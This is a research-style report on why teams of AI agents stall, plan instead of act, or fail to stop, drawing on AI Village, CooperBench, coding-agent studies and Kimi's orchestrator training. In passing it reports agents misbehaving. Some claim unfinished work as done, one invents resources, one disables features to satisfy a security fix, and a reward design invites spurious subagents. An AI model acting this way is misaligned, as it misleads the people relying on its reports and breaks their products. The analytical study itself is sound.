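
When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage across the five models shrank by 84%. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility caused most of the gap. But the researchers did not control which runs included these steps, so runs with more testing may have been better for other reasons.

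They also tried several remedies. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the five models. Making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked for three, and adding a written safety specification made this approach work reliably for all five.

The ownership view predicts the difference between making everyone responsible and making one agent responsible. But these teams finished their programs, so the experiment provides evidence about neglected work and little evidence about stalls. The effect also varied with the task. When the teams built a news recommender instead, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model.

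### Knowing when to stop

An agent with a clear job still has to decide when the job is done. Kozobarich blames the lack of a completion signal for both the overgrown plans and the early stopping in the Village, and argues that agents with open-ended goals invent their own signs of completion and often choose the wrong ones. For example, an agent may judge a plan by how thorough it looks and keep adding to it, because almost any addition makes it look more thorough. Another may take a tidy document as a sign that the work is done.

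Working in a group can make agents more likely to stop too early or to continue after the job is finished. In an invented example, five agents check whether a job is finished, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If the group stops as soon as one agent says the job is finished, it will stop an unfinished job 41% of the time. If it continues until all five agree, it will carry on with a finished job 41% of the time. A majority vote would reduce each error to less than 1%, but only if the agents' mistakes were independent, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

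An outside check avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the agents' judgement. Cursor's judge is only a partial solution because, although it is separate from the workers, it is still a model giving an opinion. Lin says agents still occasionally run for far too long and the system needs periodic fresh starts. Cursor had a better check when its agents spent over three weeks moving part of the company's own code to a different framework. Automated tests showed the new code worked, although it still needed careful review.

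There is no test for when a goal like reducing global poverty is done. A developer can set a substitute target, such as writing to ten charities by Friday, so that the agents at least know when to stop preparing. But the agents could meet that target by sending ten useless emails.

A completion signal also has no effect on talk if the harness ignores it. In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, one agent reported 13 times that the code for 11 other subtasks was passing its tests, but the harness kept running the agent.

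### Owners that do not act

Naming an owner does not always get the work done. That same notice listed Dev3 as the owner of the blocked subtask, and Dev3 had sent the notice. If the transcript is accurate, Dev3 spent 13 rounds waiting for itself. In the Village, o3 had the job of finding a venue but wrote to fewer venues than either of two agents without that job. Kyle, the agent at Ratliff's start-up, was the undisputed owner of a spreadsheet but had no tool to make it.

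Clear ownership can even produce idle talk. The agent that kept congratulating Dev1 had nothing to do because Dev1 owned all the remaining subtasks. It repeatedly asked for some of them, and letting it claim some might have helped.

Project Vend had a named manager, yet the manager and the shopkeeper still chatted all night. A defender of the view could reply that no job was waiting and nothing told the agents their work was done. But the view becomes hard to refute if a missing completion signal can explain every case that a missing owner can't. A fair test would need a group with named owners, working tools and an outside check of the result. CooperBench meets the first condition because it gave each agent its own feature to build, and the agents still coordinated badly.

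When an agent works alone, it is clear who should act. If agents working alone also plan instead of starting, the reason can't be confusion over who should act, but it could be the lack of a signal that the work is done.

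## The view that weak models are the cause and better ones will fix it

An agent can have every tool it needs and still lack the skill to use them. In 2025 many of the Village's agents wrote fluently but clicked the wrong buttons, misread their screens and lost track of what they had already done. On this view, a model that keeps failing at the other parts of a task falls back on writing, and stalls will end as models improve.

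Small errors matter because most tasks take many steps. Suppose that listing a T-shirt for sale takes 30 clicks and that any uncorrected mistake spoils the listing. An agent that gets each click right 95% of the time will succeed 21% of the time. If it noticed and corrected half of its mistakes, it would succeed 47% of the time, and an agent that gets 99% of clicks right will succeed 74% of the time. A progress report takes a few steps and rarely fails. An error-prone agent that tries to do both may therefore end the day with a report and no listing, even if it has no preference for writing.

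Clumsiness can also give agents more to write about. In September 2025 the Village's agents gave up their week of debates to document supposed software bugs. According to AI Digest, 48% of the reported bugs were impossible to reproduce. Many were probably the agents' own mistakes.

GPT-5's behaviour fits this view less well. In a week when the agents had to complete as many games as they could, GPT-5 played only Minesweeper, apparently without seeing the board properly, and kept a score sheet for the group. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025), a sceptical essay about the agents of the time, points out that GPT-5 spent one and a half of its five days writing the sheet and trying to share it. Sharing took so long because GPT-5 struggled with the dialog box for adding people, but that clumsiness doesn't explain why it tried to share the sheet at all.

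*Second Thoughts* suggests that GPT-5 lacked training in setting priorities. That is also a weakness, but if every bad choice counts as weakness, no evidence could count against the view that weak models are the cause. To test that view, we need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on whether the agent stalled, such as the model's generation or its score on a separate test.

### Old and new models in the Village

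o3 and GPT-5 often left the Village's goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. By the end of 2025, Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 do this, or invent resources as o3 had. Gemini 2.5 Pro often despaired and gave up, while Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches in a chess tournament to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 8, and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum to Sonnet's 8.

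GPT-5.2 had at most seven weeks to develop the spreadsheet habit, since its predecessor, GPT-5.1, joined only in mid-November. GPT-5 had more than four months. The chess figures measure pace and not quality, since the only checkmates came from agents that used a chess program to choose their moves. Tekofsky also writes that the agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks, which is when one would expect busy work to begin.

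There is no equally direct comparison for late 2026, but AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a profile of one of the Village's agents, lists how many chat messages 38 models sent per hour.

| Model family | Older model | Messages per hour | Newer model | Messages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | 4.9 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5 | 10.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
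| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 20.8 | V4-Pro | 2.8 |

The newer model sent fewer messages an hour in four of the five pairs, but the rate does not decline steadily. Opus 4.6 sent 0.2 messages an hour and Opus 4.8 sent 9.6. A model's rate also depends on the circumstances. GPT-5.5 sent 1.5 messages an hour in this chart and 8.7 in AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers a smaller group of agents.

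Some developers do report a threshold of ability. In October 2026 Willison described a team making a game with highly autonomous coding agents. One member said that Claude Fable 5 made this possible and that Opus 5.5 was not quite good enough.

Directing other agents may also take a stronger model than doing the work. In one version of *SwarmResearch* (2026), a system for improving programs, a lead agent only had to choose which earlier solution another agent should build on. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even with this, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the lead agent and kept MiniMax-M2.5 for improving the programs.

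### Large teams that finished the job

In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow, under a smooth external force, can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and write to other agents in their own group. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

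Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put that solution in their prompts. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

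People therefore made many of the decisions that the Village's agents had to make for themselves. They chose the problem, divided up its versions and decided when to concentrate on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided the work, though that would be more useful for understanding why groups stall.

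The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If the 10,000 agents in the successful group had sent all the messages, each would have averaged 270, or about three an hour, which is an ordinary rate for the Village. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens per message, so unless the messages were very long, most of the output was something else, presumably reasoning and code.

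OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Few groups of agents have a budget that large, and this one may have wasted much of it.

A software project succeeded on a much smaller budget. According to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026), an Anthropic researcher had 16 agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote all 100,000 lines of code for $20,000.

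### How a checkable goal differs

Proofs and compilers both come with a way to tell when the work is done. Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. A developer can compile a test program and check whether it produces the right answer. If it doesn't, the developer or an agent has a specific fault to work on next.

A check also allows a large group to succeed while most of its members achieve nothing. Suppose 10,000 agents each attempt a proof, and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. Since a checker can pick out any correct attempt, the group succeeds 99.3% of the time. If nine in ten agents only exchanged plans, the other 1,000 would still find a proof 39% of the time. Without a checker, the group would have to choose among thousands of plausible attempts, and a random choice would be right one time in 2,000.

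The Navier–Stokes result is therefore strong evidence that a group of capable agents can do very difficult work, but much weaker evidence that its members rarely stall. OpenAI also tried every other open Millennium problem and a few more, so this was its most successful attempt rather than a typical one.

Many open-ended goals have no signal that they are complete, and even measurable ones can be hard to work towards. An agent running a shop can look up its profit at any time, but a small shop sells nothing on most days, and the agent can't tell from zero sales whether to change the design, the price or the advertising. By contrast, an agent writing software can see a failed test within seconds, and the failure often shows which part is faulty.

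A check can also fail to test whether the work serves its purpose. When the game team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, Astra turned off the insecure features, which made the product more secure but caused everything to stop working.

### Training a model to run a team

If better models are the answer, part of the improvement may come from training them to work in teams. The Chinese company Moonshot has published an unusually detailed account of such training. In the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), one agent, the *orchestrator*, learns to divide a task among *subagents* that it creates as it goes. The method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning, is a form of task training with this reward:

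r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term rewards the quality of the final result y on task x. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents and is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself because it has not yet learned that delegation can help. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team calls *spurious parallelism*. The middle term is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete.

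An orchestrator could still collect both payments by handing out trivial subtasks. The Kimi Team therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the result counts in the end. It also limits the orchestrator's *critical steps*, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run side by side:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

For each stage, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then need 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 60 steps equally among the three, the stage counts as 21. Starting a fourth subagent to write progress reports would not lower that count.

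The Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did well, so it would be hard to decide which of them to reward. The team therefore keeps the subagents fixed and treats their answers as outside information, much like search results.

On tasks that required searching many sources, the swarm ran up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It also raised F1, a score that combines completeness and accuracy, from 72.8% to 79.0%. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the next version, K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps.

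These results support the idea that a model can learn to delegate. But serial collapse, in which the orchestrator works alone, is nearly the opposite of a stall caused by too much discussion. When Moonshot introduced the swarm, Kimi listed direct communication between subagents as a future addition, so the original training couldn't teach agents when to message a peer or when to leave a message unanswered.

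Training models to direct a swarm may not have taught them to work well as equals either. Kimi K2.6, which was trained this way, ended up waiting in the Village's 2026 fundraiser. That was only one copy over a few days, but it shows that such a model can still sit idle in a group with a different structure.

Other companies may train their models for teamwork without saying so. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, found only one industrial system, Kimi, whose maker, Moonshot, had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The survey also notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

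### Procedure in the Village of 2026

Newer models in the Village have still let procedure displace the goal. Claude Fable 5.1 arrived on September 1, 2026, with the goal of writing an AI safety paper and getting as many citations as possible. It collected 350,000 events from the Village's records within a day and stopped revising the paper on October 1. It then spent five weeks updating a daily record of views and downloads. After that it built a ledger of about 110 checked claims from other agents' reflections. AI Digest's profile concludes that "process outgrows purpose", though another Claude model wrote the profile and it may contain errors.

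Fable 5.1 admitted that it had published "far too many" versions of the paper, 23 in all, and that its daily record measured almost nothing about citations. The paper had none after ten weeks, which is normal for a new paper. Keeping the record took only ten minutes a day, or about four hours over five weeks of weekdays, so it can't have displaced much by itself. Fable 5.1 lost more by doing little else to get the paper cited. By its own account, it accepted "too completely" that it could not submit the paper to a major preprint server without a person's help.

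Counting messages would not have revealed this problem, because Fable 5.1 sent only 526 messages and took 14,098 computer actions, so messages were less than 4% of the total. The problem also appeared later in the work than it did in 2025, when the earlier agents wrote benchmark documents for two weeks before testing anything. Fable 5.1 did the main work first and filled the remaining time with records.

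Claude Fable 5 had an even clearer goal, to make as much profit as possible from an online shop. Between July and November 2026 it produced around fifty products and eighty fables to go with them. It also made hundreds of drawings for other agents' poems and trained a tiny language model on the Village's chat. In August it wrote that it had been "optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion" (sales). By autumn it had made about $360 from roughly 20 orders. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had made $126 from its shop in under three weeks, more than twice as much per day. Human visitors in the chat gave Opus 4 an advantage for part of that time, so this doesn't show that it was the better shopkeeper, but using a much newer model did not remove the difficulty.

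Agents produced similar excess when given other goals. In AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026), agents such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made impressive worlds for visitors to explore. Many then entered an "expansion arms race" and generated thousands of pages, far more than anyone could usefully visit, although this was at least the kind of work the organisers had asked for.

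### Will the problem fade?

In February 2026 Tekofsky expected newer agents to again get much better at long, open-ended goals if the year resembled 2025. Her later account of the fundraiser partly supports this. GPT-5.4 no longer had the sleeping and looping problems of earlier GPT models, but Tekofsky calls its repeated history searches "a new type of busy work".

*Second Thoughts* made a similar prediction in 2025, that as models overcome one weakness, people notice the next. Nobody worried about whether GPT-4 could set priorities, because it usually failed before priorities mattered. This prediction has held up better than the essay's forecast that robust agents were years away, which looks too cautious after the results of 2026.

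Kozobarich expects longer memories and better reasoning to remove many basic errors but argues that more capable models "won’t automatically make for better workplaces". In her view, many of the Village's failures come from how agents interact, so groups will still need useful shared records and ways to stay focused on the goal. The experience of the two Fable agents only partly supports this. Each had its own goal, and nobody else made it neglect that goal, but the group kept giving them side work, such as claims to check and poems to illustrate.

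The fairest test would repeat the Village's 2025 goals with the same harness and several fresh copies of each model, old and new. If the newest models spent as much of their time on unused records as o3 and GPT-5 did, that would be strong evidence against the forecast that better models will fix the problem. If they finished the work without assigned owners, outside checks or reminders from the organisers, the case for redesigning the group would be much weaker. Kozobarich's argument also implies that a model can work well alone and still stall in a group, so it would be weaker if strong models kept the same needless ledgers when working alone.

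## Whether agents working alone also plan instead of acting

Uncertainty about who should act can't be the whole cause of stalls if a lone agent also writes plans without making progress on the task. A model has the same general habits alone and in a group, so if agents stall only in groups, something besides those habits must contribute.

Some of the explanations also apply to agents working alone. A lone agent can lack a working tool or a sign that its work is done, and it can run on a weak model. The effect of chat training is harder to test with lone agents, because the training may have taught models to answer every message, and that habit shows only when someone writes to them.

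### Overthinking in lone coding agents

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models as lone agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score the records of about 4,000 runs from 0 to 10, without telling it whether each repair had worked. Scores of 0 to 3 meant the agent interacted appropriately with its environment, and scores of 8 to 10 meant it ignored feedback completely. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

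Three patterns raised the score. In *analysis paralysis*, the agent responded to an error with an intricate plan that it often never carried out. In *rogue actions*, it issued several dependent actions at once without waiting for results. In *premature disengagement*, it stopped because it had predicted the outcome instead of checking it.

Analysis paralysis looks much like the growing plans in the Village, so planning can displace action even when an agent works alone. But the score combines all three patterns, and an agent that takes rogue actions is acting too hastily, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plans too much.

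Models with higher scores solved fewer bugs. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the share of bugs solved of about 8 percentage points among models trained to reason at length and about 16 among the others. Smaller models also scored higher, so differences in general ability may explain part of this pattern.

A comparison within one model is more convincing. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, solved 21.0% of the bugs in a single attempt. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each bug and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. Differences in model ability or bug difficulty can't explain the gain, because both attempts used the same model on the same bug. However, agents may plan more because an attempt is already going badly.

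Thinking for longer was not itself the problem. With high reasoning effort, o1 had a slightly lower average score (2.4, compared with 2.8 with low effort) and solved 29.1% of the bugs.

The harness made a larger difference. When o1 could make tool calls in a built-in format instead of writing them as ordinary text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of the apparent preference for planning may therefore come from the awkwardness of writing tool calls as text. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole gain, because the built-in format raised o1's score on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

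### Slow starts and late finishes in newer agents

A slow start does not always mean that an agent has stalled. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) examined 500 runs of Qwen3-coder on the same set of bugs. The typical agent first tried to edit the program's source code 60% of the way through its actions. Measured by time to first task action, these agents would seem to have stalled for more than half the run, but they were mostly reading files, running commands and trying to reproduce the bug. Only 24 of the 500 never attempted an edit.

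This preparation seems to help. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents in April 2026. Agents that gathered information before editing, and tested more, succeeded more often. In earlier studies, failed runs were often longer than successful ones because harder bugs led to both longer runs and more failures. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same bug, the successful runs tended to be longer.

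They also found that agents built on the same model solved far more similar sets of bugs than agents that shared a harness. The difference between harnesses shrank as models improved. Cuadron and colleagues' result with o1 may therefore overstate how much the harness matters for newer models.

Lone agents waste more effort at the end of a job. In *Termination Lag* (November 2026), Cim, Topcu and Kandemir tested every version of the code that agents produced during their runs. Depending on the setup, 38–82% of successful runs had a correct repair after the first edit to the source code. In successful runs on two of the three bug collections, the steps after the first correct repair made up a median of 35–37% of all steps for Qwen3-Coder and 54–60% for Laguna-XS.2. Agents spent most of these steps checking their work and exploring the code, and in 1–8% of cases they undid the correct repair.

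Some of that checking was sensible, since a repair can be good enough to pass the benchmark's tests without the agent knowing that it is right. But each agent was solely responsible for its work and still had trouble deciding when the work was finished. The lack of a completion signal can therefore cause waste even when it is clear who should act.

Agents also get stuck outside benchmarks. *Wink* (2026) reviewed runs that users of a coding tool had marked as bad and found agents repeating the same actions or reasoning with little progress. The review covered only runs that users disliked, so it can't show how common such loops are.

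### How often to plan

In *Learning When to Plan* (September 2025), Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues varied how often a lone agent wrote a plan. The agent, Llama-3.3-70B, played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. At each step, it either wrote a plan and then acted, or just acted. Each result below is an average over 100 games.

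| When the agent planned | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps worked best, though it used about 20 times as many tokens as never planning. Planning at every step used over three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the gain over never planning.

The extra planning didn't cost the agent any moves, because the game paused while it wrote. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the loss to instability. In their account, a new plan is worth writing only if the improvement it brings exceeds the cost of its tokens, the delay, and a further cost that they write as

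C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k sets the size of the effect. Constant replanning would do no harm if the plans were perfect, but an agent with mediocre plans may head east for wood, decide a step later that it needs water to the west, and turn back.

This also happened in a second game, in which the agent had to find its way through a network while seeing only the nearby connections. Agents that planned at every step doubled back most often. Agents that never planned also doubled back often, because nothing kept them to one direction.

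An invented example shows why replanning at an intermediate frequency works best. Suppose the disruption from each new plan loses the agent 8 points, and a plan becomes 1 point less valuable with each step after the agent writes it. An agent that replans every n steps loses an average of 8/n + (n − 1)/2 points per step. It loses 8 points if it plans at every step, 3.5 if it plans every four steps, and 8 again if it plans every sixteen. In a group with a limited number of steps, writing a plan may also use up a step, which makes frequent planning even worse.

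How often an agent should plan depends on the model and the task. In Crafter, Llama 3.1 8B did sharply worse the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the network game with little or no planning, perhaps because the game was too easy to need a plan. It also did worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, though partly because it confused the marker for a plan with markers from its training.

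Models told to plan "only when necessary" often planned at every step or not at all. Training worked better. Paglieri and colleagues first had Llama 3.1 8B imitate games that included occasional plans, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for results. It scored 0.387, slightly above the best result of the much larger model, while using 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, the model that could plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of one that only acted. Task training can therefore teach an agent when to plan, but rewarding results did not help a model that had not first been trained on examples of good planning.

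Studies from 2026 also favour occasional planning. In May, *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reported that on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned all their steps at once and revised only when necessary used fewer tokens than agents that planned one step at a time, and were as accurate. Patel and colleagues stopped a coding agent just before its first source-code edit and had a separate model write one repair plan. In one setup this raised the agent's bug-solving rate by 16.8%. It worked about as well as having a model review the run repeatedly, at 11–15% of the cost. The planner in that setup was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agent may have benefited as much from that model's knowledge as from the timing of the plan.

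Removing planning altogether can hurt. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (September 2026) removed planning from the harness of Nemotron-3 30B, a fairly small model. The share of its failed runs that went wrong at finding the right file rose from 56% to 74%, which is consistent with a tendency to give up too soon.

### Knowing the right choice and making another

An agent may also work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (April 2025), using a game in which the player presses buttons with unknown average payouts. A good player has to try new buttons as well as press the best one so far. One standard method adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often, and chooses the button with the highest total.

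In 64 games of 50 steps, Google's Gemma 2 27B had to write out this method, calculate the totals and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it usually pressed the best button it had already tried (58%) instead of the one its calculations favoured (21%).

The model worked alone, so a gap between words and actions can arise without a group. The experiment shows that a model's correct statement of what to do is a poor guide to what it will do. But the model pressed a button at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that it prefers talking to acting.

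Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller versions of Gemma with reinforcement learning on the results of such games. After training, the smallest version tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and both it and a mid-sized version lost less to bad choices. *PaperGuide* (January 2026) used a similar game to compare a 7-billion-parameter model with a version trained to read scientific papers. When its reasoning was correct, the original model acted on it 41.6% of the time and the trained version 50.3%, so even the trained version failed to act on about half of its correct conclusions.

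The gap also appears in later models, though less consistently. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (July 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, given problems about where to locate in a competitive market, described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. The newer GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7–26% of cases, depending on the prompt.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026), from the same month, had four models manage a simulated stockroom. The models detected 84–88% of hidden supply problems but often ran out of stock. This is weaker evidence of a failure to act than it looks, because a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier, and the problems the models diagnosed may have been the more severe ones.

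The most recent test found a much smaller gap. In October 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman (*Reading Right, Acting Wrong*) had models choose the next action from a list in simulated households, customer service, coding and other settings. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88.4% of 19,663 situations. In 85% of its mistakes, it had correctly answered every factual question about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked. But a model can answer such questions correctly without having worked out what to do next.

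In ordinary coding, agents' thoughts and actions seem to disagree rarely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Bouzenia and Pradel found in 2025 that such disagreements occurred in 0.5–4.8% of coding agents' steps, but strongly correlated with failure. If each step independently had a 2% chance of a disagreement, a 50-step run would have a 64% chance of at least one.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (May 2026) examined models' internal activity for a cause. It reported that this activity often indicated that a model needed a tool, for example to look something up, even when the model answered without calling one. In most places inside the models, the pattern associated with needing a tool had little in common with the pattern associated with calling one.

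### Private reasoning and messages

Most of the text that a lone agent writes before acting is private reasoning, which the harness doesn't send to anyone. This reasoning uses tokens and time, as messages do, and can be just as unnecessary. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b at many points in a simple maze game and made it choose a move. The model had typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, so the second half didn't change its choice. The first half was useful, since the model's actions fitted its apparent knowledge and preferences better after reasoning than before.

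Private reasoning can also keep an agent from acting. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that wrongly concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never tried to search for it. Without the extra reasoning, it might have searched.

However, private reasoning can't trigger another agent to run. A lone agent can loop without making progress, but only within its own budget. If it writes 500 unnecessary tokens, they have no further effect unless they influence its next step. If an agent in a group sends 500 unnecessary tokens to four colleagues, the harness adds them to four other histories, and each colleague may reply.

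If a researcher counts only messages, a lone agent that reasons privately for an hour before editing a file may look more decisive than a group that discusses the same edit for an hour. Total tokens and the time until the work advances are fairer ways to compare lone agents with groups.

### The Village's lone agents

Tekofsky writes that the Village's organisers ran "a few experiments" in which a single agent worked on one of their open-ended goals, and that these agents were typically about as effective as the whole group.

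This suggests that the extra agents often added little. If the reruns lasted as long as the originals, the lone agent achieved about as much as the group with a fraction of the combined running time. But this doesn't show that lone agents stall less. One agent could match a group by working steadily while most of the group talked, or the group's result could depend mainly on its best member, as it did in the first fundraiser.

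A few runs also aren't enough to estimate how often an agent stalls. An agent that stalls in 30% of runs has a 34% chance of not stalling in three independent runs. Tekofsky doesn't give the number of reruns, the goals, the models or the time spent on plans and records. CooperBench is a better source on the effect of adding a partner because it compares one coding agent with two on the same work.

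Tekofsky thinks the best agents may be more capable alone, because weaker ones sometimes derailed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about broken software, for instance, led other agents to doubt their own computers. But working alone can also hurt performance. When the organisers repeated the gaming goal without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on. In the original run, agents announced which games they were beating, and others scored more by switching to those games.

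### What needs a group

Agents working alone can also plan too much, act against their own reasoning, keep working after the job is done, and make the empty promises that Tang and colleagues studied. Uncertainty about who should act therefore can't be the only cause of stalls.

Agents working alone do seem less prone to planning instead of acting. All but 24 of the 500 Qwen3-coder runs got as far as editing source code, while the Village's agents didn't start testing their benchmark until the organisers told them to. But the group may have little to do with that difference. The coding agents had a specific bug to repair and could run tests, whereas the Village's agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Fable 5.1 also kept up its daily record in the Village without anyone else prolonging it.

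Reply loops and the volunteer's dilemma both require at least two agents. One agent's mistake can also spread to the others in a group. If o3 had been working alone, it might still have invented its mailing list, but no other agents would have wasted time on it.

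## Whether the messages help the work

A message crowds out action only if the steps, tokens or time it uses would have done more good elsewhere. Researchers can measure this by giving the same job to one agent, to a group that can talk and to a group that can't.

### Two programmers and a message tool

Khatua and colleagues ran all three versions in January 2026. CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same program, and each agent sees only its own. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the researchers' solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents have to agree on who changes what. Software then merges the agents' work and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

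Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. The paper's abstract reports a smaller average loss of 30%, but the counts in its appendix imply a 46% loss for the five models combined.

| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
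| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

A single agent has the advantage of seeing both descriptions, and its work doesn't have to be merged with anyone else's. People working in pairs lack these advantages too, but they cope better. In the version of the paper presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers completed nine in ten tasks under constraints where agents completed three in ten. Even when each agent was able to build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

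### Fewer conflicts but no more finished work

Messages helped the agents avoid conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 14% of tasks without messages and 20% with them. Khatua and colleagues then retried the failures, first with a merge that kept both agents' changes wherever they clashed, then with a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After these retries, pairs with and without messages both passed 28% of tasks, so the messages had mostly prevented problems that a simple program could fix afterwards.

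The messages don't seem to have taken steps that the coding needed, either. They took as many as a fifth of the steps, but when Khatua and colleagues raised the limit of 100 actions, the agents did not produce more working code. So talk did not crowd out action here in the strict sense.

The prompt also required some of this talk. Agents had to share their approach early, with line numbers, and send a final status update before stopping. Plans, questions and updates each made up about a third of the messages. A final update can help only if the partner is still working, so a good part of the updates may have been useless messages that the prompt required.

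Many messages were faulty as well. Some repeated what the sender had just said, as when an agent announced twice in a row that it had added certain lines to a file. Some questions went unanswered, including one agent's question about which of two approaches its partner preferred. Some agents also reported promised work as done when it was missing from the merged program.

Better messages would not have prevented all of these failures. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to an agent that had been told clearly what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. Broken promises accounted for 32%, and failures to share information or answer questions for 26%. In one case, an agent said it was adding a certain section and warned its partner not to add it too. The partner added it anyway, with a mistake, and the merge kept the partner's version.

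Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner whose files they can't see. They did not test this, but later experiments show that agents work together much better when they can see each other's code.

### Sharing code instead of describing it

CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, ran the full set of tasks with GPT-5.5 in May. In the best arrangement, a lead agent and a teammate had a task list and a scratchpad where they could share code, and the lead combined their work at the end. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* removed parts of this arrangement, one at a time, on 50 pairs of features.

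| Arrangement (GPT-5.5) | Full benchmark | Passed, of 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | not run | 13 |
| One agent | 56% | 24 |
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 51% | 28 |
| Led team | 61% | 31 |
| Led team without the scratchpad | not run | 15 |
| Led team without the task list | not run | 20 |
| Led team without the "protocol" | 62% | 35 |

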